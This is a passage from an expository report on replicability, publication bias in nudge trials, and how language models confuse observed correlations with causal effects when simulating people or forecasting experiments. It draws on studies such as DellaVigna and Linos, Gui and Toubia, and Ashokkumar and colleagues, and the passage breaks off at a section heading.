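Later attempts have been better but uneven. The Center for Open Science ran a public contest in which teams submitted a probability that each claim would replicate. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. None of the 10 teams in the first round beat 0.25, but all 15 in the second round did, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*.

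The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, and only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline. Still, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 61% of the claims teams rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 29% of those they rated least likely. The teams were overconfident about the claims they rated highest, possibly because they had learned from earlier rounds in which more claims replicated, but it is hard to be sure because the round had only 41 claims.

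A simple, low-cost statistic called predictive power may forecast whether findings will replicate about as well as prediction markets do. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), it had a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets. Both are only slightly better than 0.25, the score from always guessing 50%. A model could reasonably use such forecasts to trust some papers more than others, but not to decide which individual findings to act on.

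### A finding can replicate perfectly and still be no guide to action

Replication tests whether a pattern is real, but not whether it is causal. In the invented population where journals do nothing, every large survey would find the same 24-point gap in happiness between people who keep a journal and people who don't. That finding would count as replicated under all 13 of SCORE's definitions. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share confounds or faulty measures, so their results can agree even when the interpretation is wrong.

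Replicating a survey's findings adds almost nothing to the case for intervening, although a failed replication is a reason to doubt a psychological claim.

Readers can't rely on a paper's wording to tell whether the researchers assigned people to a treatment or only observed them. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) collected 81,132 biomedical papers on observational studies. They trained a program to recognise causal wording, such as "increase", "lead to" or "effective in", and ran it on the conclusion in each paper's abstract. It found at least one causal claim in 31% of the conclusions.

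The count leaves out hedged statements such as "may increase", which Wang and Yu grouped with correlations. They also excluded papers whose conclusions made neither causal nor correlational claims, so the share among all observational papers would be lower. They didn't judge whether each causal claim was justified, and some observational studies use methods that can support one. Causal wording was more common in papers by less-published authors, by smaller teams and in lower-ranked journals. Wang and Yu adjusted for study design and hundreds of topics, so wording seems to depend partly on who is writing, not only on the strength of the evidence.

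Language models learn from claims like "X increases Y" in abstracts, the most widely copied part of a paper. Such a claim looks the same whether it comes from a trial or a survey.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Research on nudges shows how much published findings can overstate effects even when confounding is not the problem. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options and prices essentially the same. Examples include a reminder, a simpler form or a note about what most other people do. The idea became popular with governments after Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*, and more than 200 public bodies around the world set up teams to apply it.

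DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two of the largest American teams. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the Behavioral Insights Team's North American office worked mainly with cities. Their nudges included a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan and a postcard asking people to repair their homes. The teams had kept a report on every trial they ran, whatever the result, and 87% of those trials had never appeared in an academic paper. DellaVigna and Linos compared them with nudge trials from academic journals:

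| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Total participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of the nudge | +8.7 points | +1.4 points |

The journal trials closely resemble the invented vaccination trials. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, compared with 0.8 points for a typical government trial. Journal papers whose strongest result was just above the threshold for significance outnumbered those just below it by more than four to one. The government trials showed no such jump.

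DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published. When they corrected for this, the average published effect fell from 8.7 percentage points to 3.2 (standard error 1.9).

Academics also used different nudges. They more often spoke to people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. The effect of these differences is hard to separate from publication bias, because face-to-face nudges tend to have fewer participants and may also actually work better. In the final version of the paper, *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academic skill doesn't seem to explain the gap, since government trials that involved academics had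 an average effect of only 1.0 point.

Both sets of trials randomly assigned people to conditions, except for one or two of the journal studies, so confounding can't account for the fall from 8.7 to 1.4. Random assignment ensures that the average over all the trials is about right, but the average over the trials that journals chose to print can still be wrong. Random assignment also doesn't ensure that a nudge that works face to face on a university campus will work as a letter from a city council.

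Before publishing, DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. The researchers suspect that most forecasters had relied on published studies and underestimated publication bias. People who ran nudges professionally were much more accurate, with a median forecast of 1.95 points, presumably because they had seen many nudges have little effect. A language model's training is closer to that of the forecasters who relied on published studies.

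An increase in take-up of 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2% to 18.6%, may still be worth having. It is a relative increase of about 8%, and adding a sentence to a letter the government was already sending costs almost nothing.

The 8.7 was too high even as an average of published results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) read the studies with the largest effects for *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on their blog Data Colada. The top three effects all came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket, where telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands apparently raised the organic share of banana sales from 25% to 76%. The comparison group was the previous week's sales, so this wasn't a properly randomised trial. Another large effect came from a study of school lunches that compared schools with both nudges and a professional chef to schools with neither.

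DellaVigna and Linos then checked the 37 largest effects, dropped the faulty ones and got a new average of 6.4 points for the journal studies, still 5 points above the government teams' average.

### Is there such a thing as the effect of nudging?

The government records are complete, but most reviewers have only the published studies and must estimate what is missing. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 published effects and found that nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average nudged person would show more of the intended behaviour than about 67% of people who had no nudge. The team found signs of publication bias, which they called moderate, and kept 0.43 as their main estimate.

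Two groups reanalysed the same data within months. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined two types of correction. One type estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published, and adjusts for the missing ones. The other checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. They averaged over many versions of both, giving more weight to those that fit the data better, and estimated a mean effect of 0.04. Szászi and colleagues used a model of the first type and estimated −0.01.

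Maier and colleagues' analysis left open whether nudges have an average effect, because the data were almost exactly as probable if that effect was zero as if it wasn't. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11, and the data were about three times as probable with a real average effect as without one. The evidence for a zero average was fairly strong only for some kinds of nudge, such as giving people information.

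*Meaningless Means #1* (2022), a Data Colada post, objects to both the 0.43 and the corrected figures. It examines the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories. The largest effect on food choices, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria study in which customers who were served 50% more pasta ate more. The smallest, −0.24, came from moving the vegetarian dishes to their own part of a menu. The average of these two effects, 1.42, describes neither and doesn't predict the effect of a third intervention. Barbara Rolls, who ran the pasta study, told Data Colada that it hadn't involved a nudge.

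They also found it implausible that the average could be zero. Some nudges clearly have large effects, so other nudges would have to backfire just as strongly to cancel them out.

Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They agreed that nudges differ greatly and said that, with hindsight, they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title. But they defended the average as a protection against being fooled by individual studies. One of Data Colada's examples was a trial of bedtime text messages for teenagers. The messages had no detectable effect overall, but a subgroup of 20 white participants slept longer, by 1.18 standard deviations, and only this result went into Mertens's data. Maier's team combined it with the corrected average for reminders:

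revised estimate = w × (the study's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average for similar studies)

The weight w is larger when the study is precise and when true effects vary a lot between interventions. Here w is about 5%, so the revised estimate is only 0.07. Without this averaging, a model giving advice after reading only the sleep study would expect a very large benefit.

This defence works only if the average is right, and the average depends on an assumption. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, shows that the correction models assume the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. In the data, 91% of estimates are positive, and most of them are small. If the curve is symmetrical and centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and those results must be going unpublished. If instead few nudges backfire,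 most do very little and a few do a lot, the published record would look the same with far fewer results missing. The published results alone can't show which account is true.

The reanalysis uses a method that avoids the assumption. It estimates an average of 0.37 among positive results, although the plausible range is 0.14 to 0.60. It also estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

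Given these figures, it is hard to argue that the published successes are mostly flukes. The figures are less helpful to someone choosing a new nudge, who doesn't know in advance whether it will succeed. The government trials are better evidence for that choice, because nobody has to guess which results are missing. Their average effect of 1.4 points is roughly 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to Maier's corrected figure. The two figures cover different mixes of nudges, though, so the match may be partly luck.

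Other recent reviews mostly agree. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a review that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The review found a small positive average effect, which became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 effects from field studies that encouraged people, without paying them, to do things such as save energy and recycle. Before correction, the average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in studies with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in larger ones. After correction, the average across all the studies was zero, with strong statistical support.

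That correction relies almost entirely on the difference between small and large studies. When Hardaker's team used only models of selective publication, the evidence no longer favoured either side. Small studies may show larger effects because journals don't publish the failures, or because a researcher who works with 50 households can visit each one. Even if the second explanation is right, the small studies would poorly predict the effect of posting leaflets to a whole country. A study needs about 40,000 participants to detect an effect of 0.03 reliably, and most of the studies had far fewer.

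### Nudges that fail at scale and nudges that work

Suppose a college texts its students to remind them to apply for financial aid, and more of them apply. The government then sends similar messages to every student in the country, and the number of applications hardly changes.

Effects can shrink like this even if the original result was correct. *Scaling Nudges* examines 123 randomised trials of nudges and two trials of messages about COVID-19 vaccination that involved more than 330,000 people. Nudges had less effect on people who were initially unlikely to do what was encouraged than on people already fairly inclined to do it. A reminder can help someone who meant to get vaccinated and forgot, but it gives no new reason to someone who doesn't want the vaccine. A nudge that works on willing volunteers may therefore have little effect on the people a government most wants to reach.

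Effects were also smaller when researchers measured behaviour broadly, because a narrow measure can miss substitution. For example, if a text message persuades people to get vaccinated at one pharmacy chain instead of at their doctor's, the chain records more vaccinations while the total number of vaccinated people stays the same.

Defaults have the best record of any kind of nudge. A default is what happens to people who do nothing, such as being enrolled in a pension plan unless they opt out. The government teams could rarely change defaults, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did, so the 1.4-point figure doesn't measure their effect. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a review of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat eating in places such as canteens. Twelve changed the default, and this was the only type that worked.

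The size of the benefit is less certain. In Maier's reanalysis, the category that covers defaults and other changes to how a choice is set up had a corrected average effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.23 when the team used only the most precise results. Both estimates are compatible with anything from zero to more than 0.4. The effects of individual defaults also vary widely. In one experiment that Data Colada describes, economists registering for a conference could pay a fee to offset the carbon emissions of their travel. The share who paid was 39% when they had to opt in and 44% when they had to opt out.

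Defaults probably work better than reminders because they depend less on psychology. A reminder works only if people notice it and then act. A default changes the outcome for everyone who does nothing, whatever their reasons, so whoever sets it doesn't need a correct theory of what motivates people.

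## How a language model can treat an observed pattern as an effect

Even a model trained only on sound and complete research would forecast badly if it misread the question. Someone who asks how many people will buy a product if a shop sets its price at $10 wants P(purchase | do(price = $10)). The model may instead answer with P(purchase | price = $10), the share of people who buy in the kind of shop that charges $10.

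Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this with 40 grocery and household products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola that Walmart sold for $8.26. They gave each product 11 prices, from nothing to twice the usual price in steps of 20%. For each product, they sent GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a short description of a shopper looking at it in a grocery store, changing only the price. They repeated each request 50 times and counted how often the simulated shopper bought the product.

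The researchers also had the model fill in blanks in the scene. In one version, the shopper had bought the product before, and the model had to supply the price paid then. The higher the current price, the higher the past price it filled in. When the current price was higher, it also filled in a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date.

The past price is the clearest sign of the problem, because a shop can't change today what a customer paid last month. In a randomised trial, people shown a high price and people shown a low one have the same past on average. In the simulation, the two groups had different pasts and were in different shops, so comparing the prices also meant comparing those circumstances.

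Gui and Toubia then put similar questions to 991 people from a representative American sample, with prices drawn at random. People's demand fell as the price rose, as economists would expect, whereas the model's demand rose at first and then fell. This initial rise remained even without the zero price, so it wasn't only due to free groceries, an odd case that training text probably seldom covers.

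Ordinary shopping records could easily produce a rising demand curve. Shops charge more where and when people want a product, so high prices and high sales can go together even though raising a price discourages buyers. The two results show only that invented circumstances and strange demand occurred together, so they don't prove that this pattern caused the model's curve to rise.

### Two questions in one prompt

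Gui and Toubia blame the prompt more than the model. They define a prompting strategy as a rule *s* that turns each question a researcher has in mind into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt:

s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p, where a₁ ≠ a₂

The prompt "The product is priced at $10. Do you purchase it?" could mean either what the customer does when someone sets the price at $10 or what the customer does when the price happens to be $10. When the answers differ, a reply that is right for one question is wrong for the other. A more capable model has the same problem, because nothing in the prompt indicates which question is meant.

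The proof is short and leaves open which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia expect the observational one, because most training text describes things as they happened. In their simplest account, purchases Y depend on the price D and on everything else, U, so that Y = βD + U. The effect of the price is β, but a model that learned from ordinary records would learn

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

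The second term measures how much the other influences on purchases rise or fall with the price. It is zero if someone sets prices at random. Suppose each extra dollar in price causes 2 fewer sales, but prices tend to be higher where demand is higher, so each extra dollar also goes with 3 more sales. The records would then show a gain of 1 sale per dollar.

The people in the survey read nearly the same words and did not make this mistake. They already had a budget, a usual shop and a history of buying or not buying Coca-Cola, none of which a price on a screen could change. A simulated shopper has only what the prompt states and what the model infers from it.

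The theorem covers only models that must give one answer. A chatbot in conversation can ask which question the user means, or answer both.

### Why background details help only in part

Describing the shopper and the shop more fully leaves the model less to infer, which can reduce the error without eliminating it. Statisticians do something similar when they adjust for confounders. When Gui and Toubia gave the simulated shoppers ages, incomes and other demographic details, the demand curve improved but was still wrong.

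Fixing the competitor's price created a new problem. With a rival drink at $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know what the rival costs, and some prefer Coca-Cola anyway. The simulated customers gave the rival's price too much weight because the description mentioned it, a tendency psychologists call focalism. A statistician who adjusts for the rival's price after a survey doesn't have this problem, because the shoppers have already made their choices.

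To measure the trade-off, Gui and Toubia used a panel of people who had answered the same shopping questions and also taken many psychological tests. With 14 demographic details in the prompt, the predicted purchase rates differed from the real ones by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Adding one score, for how easily each person spends money, cut the error to 9.7 points. Adding more details, including attitudes to risk, numeracy and environmental views, raised it to 20.3 points. The researchers could tell when to stop adding details only because they had the human answers, and anyone who already has those answers doesn't need the simulation.

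Extra details can also make a prompt more ambiguous. Suppose the customer has just read an article about sugar and health, and now sees Coca-Cola with 39 grams of sugar per can at $4.99. The question could be about the effect of the price, the article or the sugar content, and each would have a different answer.

### Telling the model about the experiment

In experiments on people, researchers usually hide the design so that participants don't try to give the answers they think the researchers want. Gui and Toubia tried revealing it to the model. In the new prompt, they asked it to predict how a customer would answer a survey, and explained that the survey drew the price at random from a stated range and showed the customer only one price. Across GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, this cut the average error by 1% to just over 60%.

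They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In one version they mixed in 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which were useless for this purpose because they included nobody who had decided against buying. These are the average errors in percentage points, with the same kind of prompt in training and testing:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary prompt | Prompt describing the experiment |
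|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey answers | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Survey answers and Amazon purchases | 23.3 | 12.0 |

The results in the top row are poor in both columns. Answering 50% every time could never miss by more than 50 points, and the model with the ordinary prompt did worse than that. Data from a real experiment helped far more than better wording did. The wording reduced the error by the largest proportion in the bottom row, where it identified which training examples came from an experiment and cut the error almost in half.

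The ordinary prompt also told the model that it was a customer, while the new one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from this change of role, which makes the new prompt itself a fat-handed intervention. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises a separate worry that describing the experiment may change the psychological process researchers want to simulate. A model told that it is forecasting a price experiment may reason like an economist instead of a shopper. That is a serious drawback for studying how shoppers think, but it hardly matters if the only goal is an accurate forecast.

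### An illustration with a journal

The same reasoning applies to psychological prompts. In an invented example, the designer of a well-being app wants to know whether the app should suggest keeping a journal, and tests the idea on simulated users. One prompt reads "Maya is 34 and works in an office. She keeps a journal. Is she happy?" The other is identical except that it says she doesn't keep a journal.

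Suppose the model has perfectly learned the statistics of the population in which stable lives lead to both journals and happiness, and journals do nothing. To predict whether Maya is happy, it averages over the kinds of life she might have:

P(happy | journal) = Σ P(happy | journal, life) × P(life | journal)

Four fifths of journal keepers have stable lives, so the Maya who keeps a journal probably has one, and the model's answer for her is 72%. The Maya who doesn't keep a journal probably has an unsettled life, and the answer for her is 48%. The designer concludes that journals raise happiness by 24 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. The model's facts and arithmetic are correct, but its two answers describe women who probably differ in how stable their lives are, as well as in whether they keep a journal.

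If both prompts included the fact that Maya has steady work and few crises, the model would answer 80% both times, and the false effect would disappear. But the designer would have to know to mention her stability. If the prompts instead included the fact that a coin toss had decided whether Maya would keep a journal, a model that used this information properly would answer 60% both times, because a coin toss gives no information about her life.

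*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in general and calls it user drift. In its example, a researcher tests two AI health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms, so the model simulating him may play a serious athlete. The other talks in general terms, and the model may play someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

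Lin and colleagues propose checking for drift by asking the simulated person about something that the intervention cannot have changed, such as their race. They then compare the answers under the two conditions:

distance = ½ × Σ | P(answer | condition 1) − P(answer | condition 2) |

The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the Maya example, 80% of the Mayas have stable lives in one condition and 20% in the other, so the distance is 0.6. In practice, chance alone makes the measured distance slightly higher than 0 even when the distributions are the same. A low distance is reassuring only if the question is about a trait that would change along with the traits that matter.

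The researchers found such shifts in several major families of models, both open and proprietary. They could reduce the bias by holding fixed the details that were clearly connected to both the intervention and the outcome. Doing the same with less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse, much as in the shopping simulations.

A chatbot advising a real user about keeping a journal has to imagine that user some months after starting one, but what it has learned about people who keep journals comes mostly from those who chose to.

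### What text can teach about causes

A clearer question helps only if the model has the causal knowledge to answer it. Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that more data of the same kind can't remove confounding, so a learner needs either expert knowledge or data from interventions. Researchers disagree about how much of either, if any, a model gets from reading text.

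Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models only repeat causal knowledge that people have written down. They accept the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that observations alone almost never determine what interventions would do, but they argue that the text a model learns from may state causal facts directly. For example, a model can learn from a Wikipedia sentence that altitude lowers temperature, whereas a scientist can learn this by measuring both in many places.

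Their formal version uses one causal model, M₁, to describe the world and another, M₂, to describe statements about the world. M₂ is "meta" to M₁ if observing M₂ is enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁. In their example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because wealth leads to both. M₂ contains the causal diagram, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes. Anyone who reads the diagram can tell, without running an experiment, that handing out chocolate would not win prizes.

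"Causal Parrots" conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to predict that data. The paper admits that this is close to impossible to check, because one would have to trace each answer to its source. Its experiments instead test how reliable the answers are. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions about chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?"

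One of the team's own results is some evidence against the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and its training text can't have contained causal facts about them. But it could have copied the pattern of reasoning from other text. The team also suspects, without proof, that GPT-4's training data included an early version of some of the tests.

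*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) rejects the assumption that a model which learns passively learns only from observations. A language model can learn the results of experiments from scientific papers, even though it did not run the experiments. Text also contains explanations and step-by-step accounts of people changing one thing after another, for instance to find a fault in a program.

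Researchers tested whether a neural network could learn how to investigate something new only by imitating recordings of an expert program. In each round, the expert faced five connected variables. It changed each one in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It discovered the link through its own experiments and achieved nearly the best possible score. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of a strategy based on correlations.

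The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out which feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. In all four worked examples in the prompt, the answer was one of the same two features. Chinchilla could still solve cases where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

In another experiment, explanations helped even when the data were perfectly confounded. During training, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. This is encouraging if the explanations are true, but a network would presumably learn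 a false explanation just as well.

Both sides agree that text contains causal facts and that models repeat them. They disagree about whether a model can work out cause and effect in a case that no text has described. Members of Zečević's team wrote in an earlier paper that one cannot expect any causal generalisation from such models. Lampinen and colleagues show that a model can at least generalise a method for discovering causes, provided that it can run experiments before it has to answer. They don't claim that a model can overcome confounding by reading alone, and their tests used small, tidy systems.

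A third group, Kıcıman and colleagues, took an optimistic view in 2023 but didn't settle this point. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kıcıman's group found models could tell cause from effect using only the names of the variables, and did better than statistical methods. Zečević's team replied that high scores on the standard set of 108 pairs prove little. Some of the pairs are common knowledge, and the people who compiled the set don't guarantee that all its answers are right. Both views can be right, since a model that knows only from reading that altitude affects temperature still has useful knowledge.

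A model that only repeats what it has read can still give valuable advice. If it accurately repeats the result of a large trial of expressive writing, it will advise people better than a model that reasons brilliantly from the observation that people who keep journals are happy. But the training text also includes the magazine article that claims enormous benefits, and abstracts that describe observational studies in causal terms. Zečević and colleagues note that a model that learns from statements will learn the false ones too. The experimental method that Lampinen's team taught its network helps little here, because a chatbot answering a single question about journals can't first run an experiment on the user.

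### Tests of causal judgement

Suppose 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't take it. These figures give no reason to think the pill works. Psychologists use the contingency judgement task to test whether people see this, and many don't.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 medical scenarios they had written. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients, and recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. The models rated each treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective". The correct rating was always 0, but the median ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 50 for Claude and 45 for Gemini. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, Claude did 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%.

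The test probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, which would push ratings above the correct answer of 0. The treatment had no effect in any of the scenarios, so it is unclear whether the models would have rated a real effect higher. Some scenarios involved established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, and information from training could justify rating those above 0. But it can't explain the ratings for made-up treatments such as "Glimber medicine", which were if anything slightly higher.

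A different test, *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025), used 3,008 pairs of statements from school materials and asked 21 open models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, whether one statement explained the other. Two statements can both be true without one explaining the other, as with "the cerebellum coordinates movement" and "the medulla controls coughing and sneezing."

When both statements were true, the smallest Llama 3 model accepted 12% of the real explanations and rejected 87% of the false ones. The largest accepted 85% of the real explanations and rejected 64% of the false ones, so it was much better overall but more likely to accept a false explanation. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, no model scored above 0.55. Not all larger models accepted so many false explanations. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, judged 78% of each kind correctly.

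The researchers conclude that models mistake similarity of topic for causation, but their evidence is thin. The false explanations Phi-4 accepted were more similar in meaning to the other statement than those it rejected, but only by about a third of the usual spread in similarity. Many of the questions, such as why an angle is 110 degrees, also have little to do with interventions.

Du and colleagues tested models on a problem closer to that of someone who wants to know whether a treatment works. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 15 kinds of statistical trap, each with five datasets and five versions of the question. The easiest version about confounding names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 61% of the available marks on the easiest versions and 18% on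 the hardest. When the models could write and run code to analyse the data, o4-mini scored 57% and 33%.

Part of this drop may come from how answers are marked, since an answer to the hardest version loses marks if it doesn't discuss a confounder that the question never mentioned. But a user asking for advice won't mention the confounder either, so a good adviser has to bring it up.

In a separate demonstration, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink and people's health. They called the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, and paired each name once with data showing a benefit and once with data showing harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial all four times. Each model was therefore right in two cases out of four, apparently without using the data. If the same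 thing happens with psychological data, models would tend to call a practice with a wholesome name, such as "gratitude journal", beneficial even when the data showed harm.

### What newer models can and cannot yet do

All the models in those tests are now old, and the best current models do far better on formal causal questions. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, reported that seventeen earlier models performed close to chance at working out which causal claims followed from a list of correlations. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data analysis, gives GPT-6 pass rates of 96% and 90% in its two rankings, compared with 81% and 69% for GPT-5.5.

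*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models can answer a causal question and whether they can work out what to ask. In the first part, the researchers specified the question, and the models could request data or run simulated experiments to answer it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 100% of the basic questions right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%. GPT-6 Astra got 62% with the same set-up, so not every leading model can do even this part reliably.

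In the second part, a system such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward had started to perform badly. The models could adjust about 25 controls and had 15 experiments to find a remedy. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses didn't help. To succeed, a model had to achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the best at answering specified questions, succeeded in less than 4%.

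These results are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the parrot theory. The models could not have learned from any text which control mattered in a system the researchers had generated at random, yet Astra found a working remedy in 61% of the cases built around a confounded chain of causes. Lampinen and colleagues' claim that a model can learn how to experiment looks correct, but current models are also trained on tasks where they act and see the results, so passive reading may not fully explain this ability.

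The models failed mostly because of the experiments they chose. Models that happened to test a working remedy almost always recommended it. The strongest models usually tried the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination.

In one type of case, as with psychological advice, the treatment helps one subgroup and harms another. Astra found a remedy in about 1 in 18 attempts, and Sol and Opus never did. These cases were hard partly because they also had a second cause that needed its own remedy, and the models almost never repaired two independent causes in other cases either.

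Good scores on such tests don't show that a model avoids causal mistakes in an ordinary conversation, because the test questions make it clear that they are about causes. When a user writes "I've been low lately, should I start a journal?", nothing signals that causes matter, and the model may assume things about the rest of the user's life without any explicit causal reasoning. Gui and Toubia's models improved when the prompt described the experiment, and o4-mini did much better when the question named the confounder, so in both cases the models could do more than they did without the added information.

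There is much less evidence about these unprompted assumptions in the newest models, but Lin and colleagues' check would be an easy way to get some. A researcher could give a current model the two descriptions of Maya and ask what her parents did for a living. If the answers differed systematically, the researcher could not safely treat the gap between the model's two forecasts of her happiness as the effect of the journal.

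## How accurately language models forecast the effects of experiments

Despite these weaknesses, language models can forecast the results of many experiments quite well. The best-known evidence is a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. The researchers who ran these experiments had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out disappointing results.

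Ashokkumar's team made its forecasts with simulated participants, meaning a language model prompted to answer as a described person would. Bickley, an economist who wrote an article about the study, explains the procedure. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, received a description of a hypothetical respondent, one of the messages and a survey question, and estimated how that person would answer. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would with real ones:

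predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

If simulated support for a tax averages 47 out of 100 with an argument in its favour and 40 without one, the predicted effect is 7 points.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The study's 2024 preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. Bickley notes that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

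Survey experiments probably avoid much of the trouble that Gui and Toubia had with their simulated shoppers. A message in a survey suggests little about its reader, unlike a price or a journaling habit. The treatment also consists of words, so the model can receive exactly what the human participants received.

GPT-4's training data might have included the results. To check, the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted online before that data ended. The correlation remained high for these studies, whose results GPT-4 could not have memorized. Its training data may well have included reports of similar experiments, but human experts who make forecasts have also read such reports.

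### Models and human forecasters

The model was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. That average is hard to match because individual errors partly cancel out.

Combining the model's forecasts with the human ones worked better than using either alone, according to Bickley, so the two must make partly different mistakes. If two forecasts have equally large errors, and those errors have a correlation of ρ, then

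squared error of the average = squared error of one forecast × (1 + ρ) / 2

If the model's errors and the people's errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging their forecasts removes a quarter of the squared error. If they made identical mistakes, averaging would not reduce the error at all.

An earlier paper, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared forecasts of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5. In one experiment, the small difference between GPT-4 and the experts means little, but the large difference between the two models means more. In a second study, volunteers from a university's pool made better forecasts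 when they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot.

A model can predict as well as people do and still forecast poorly. Human forecasters expected the government nudges studied by DellaVigna and Linos to have almost three times their true effect.

### Why the order can be right and the sizes wrong

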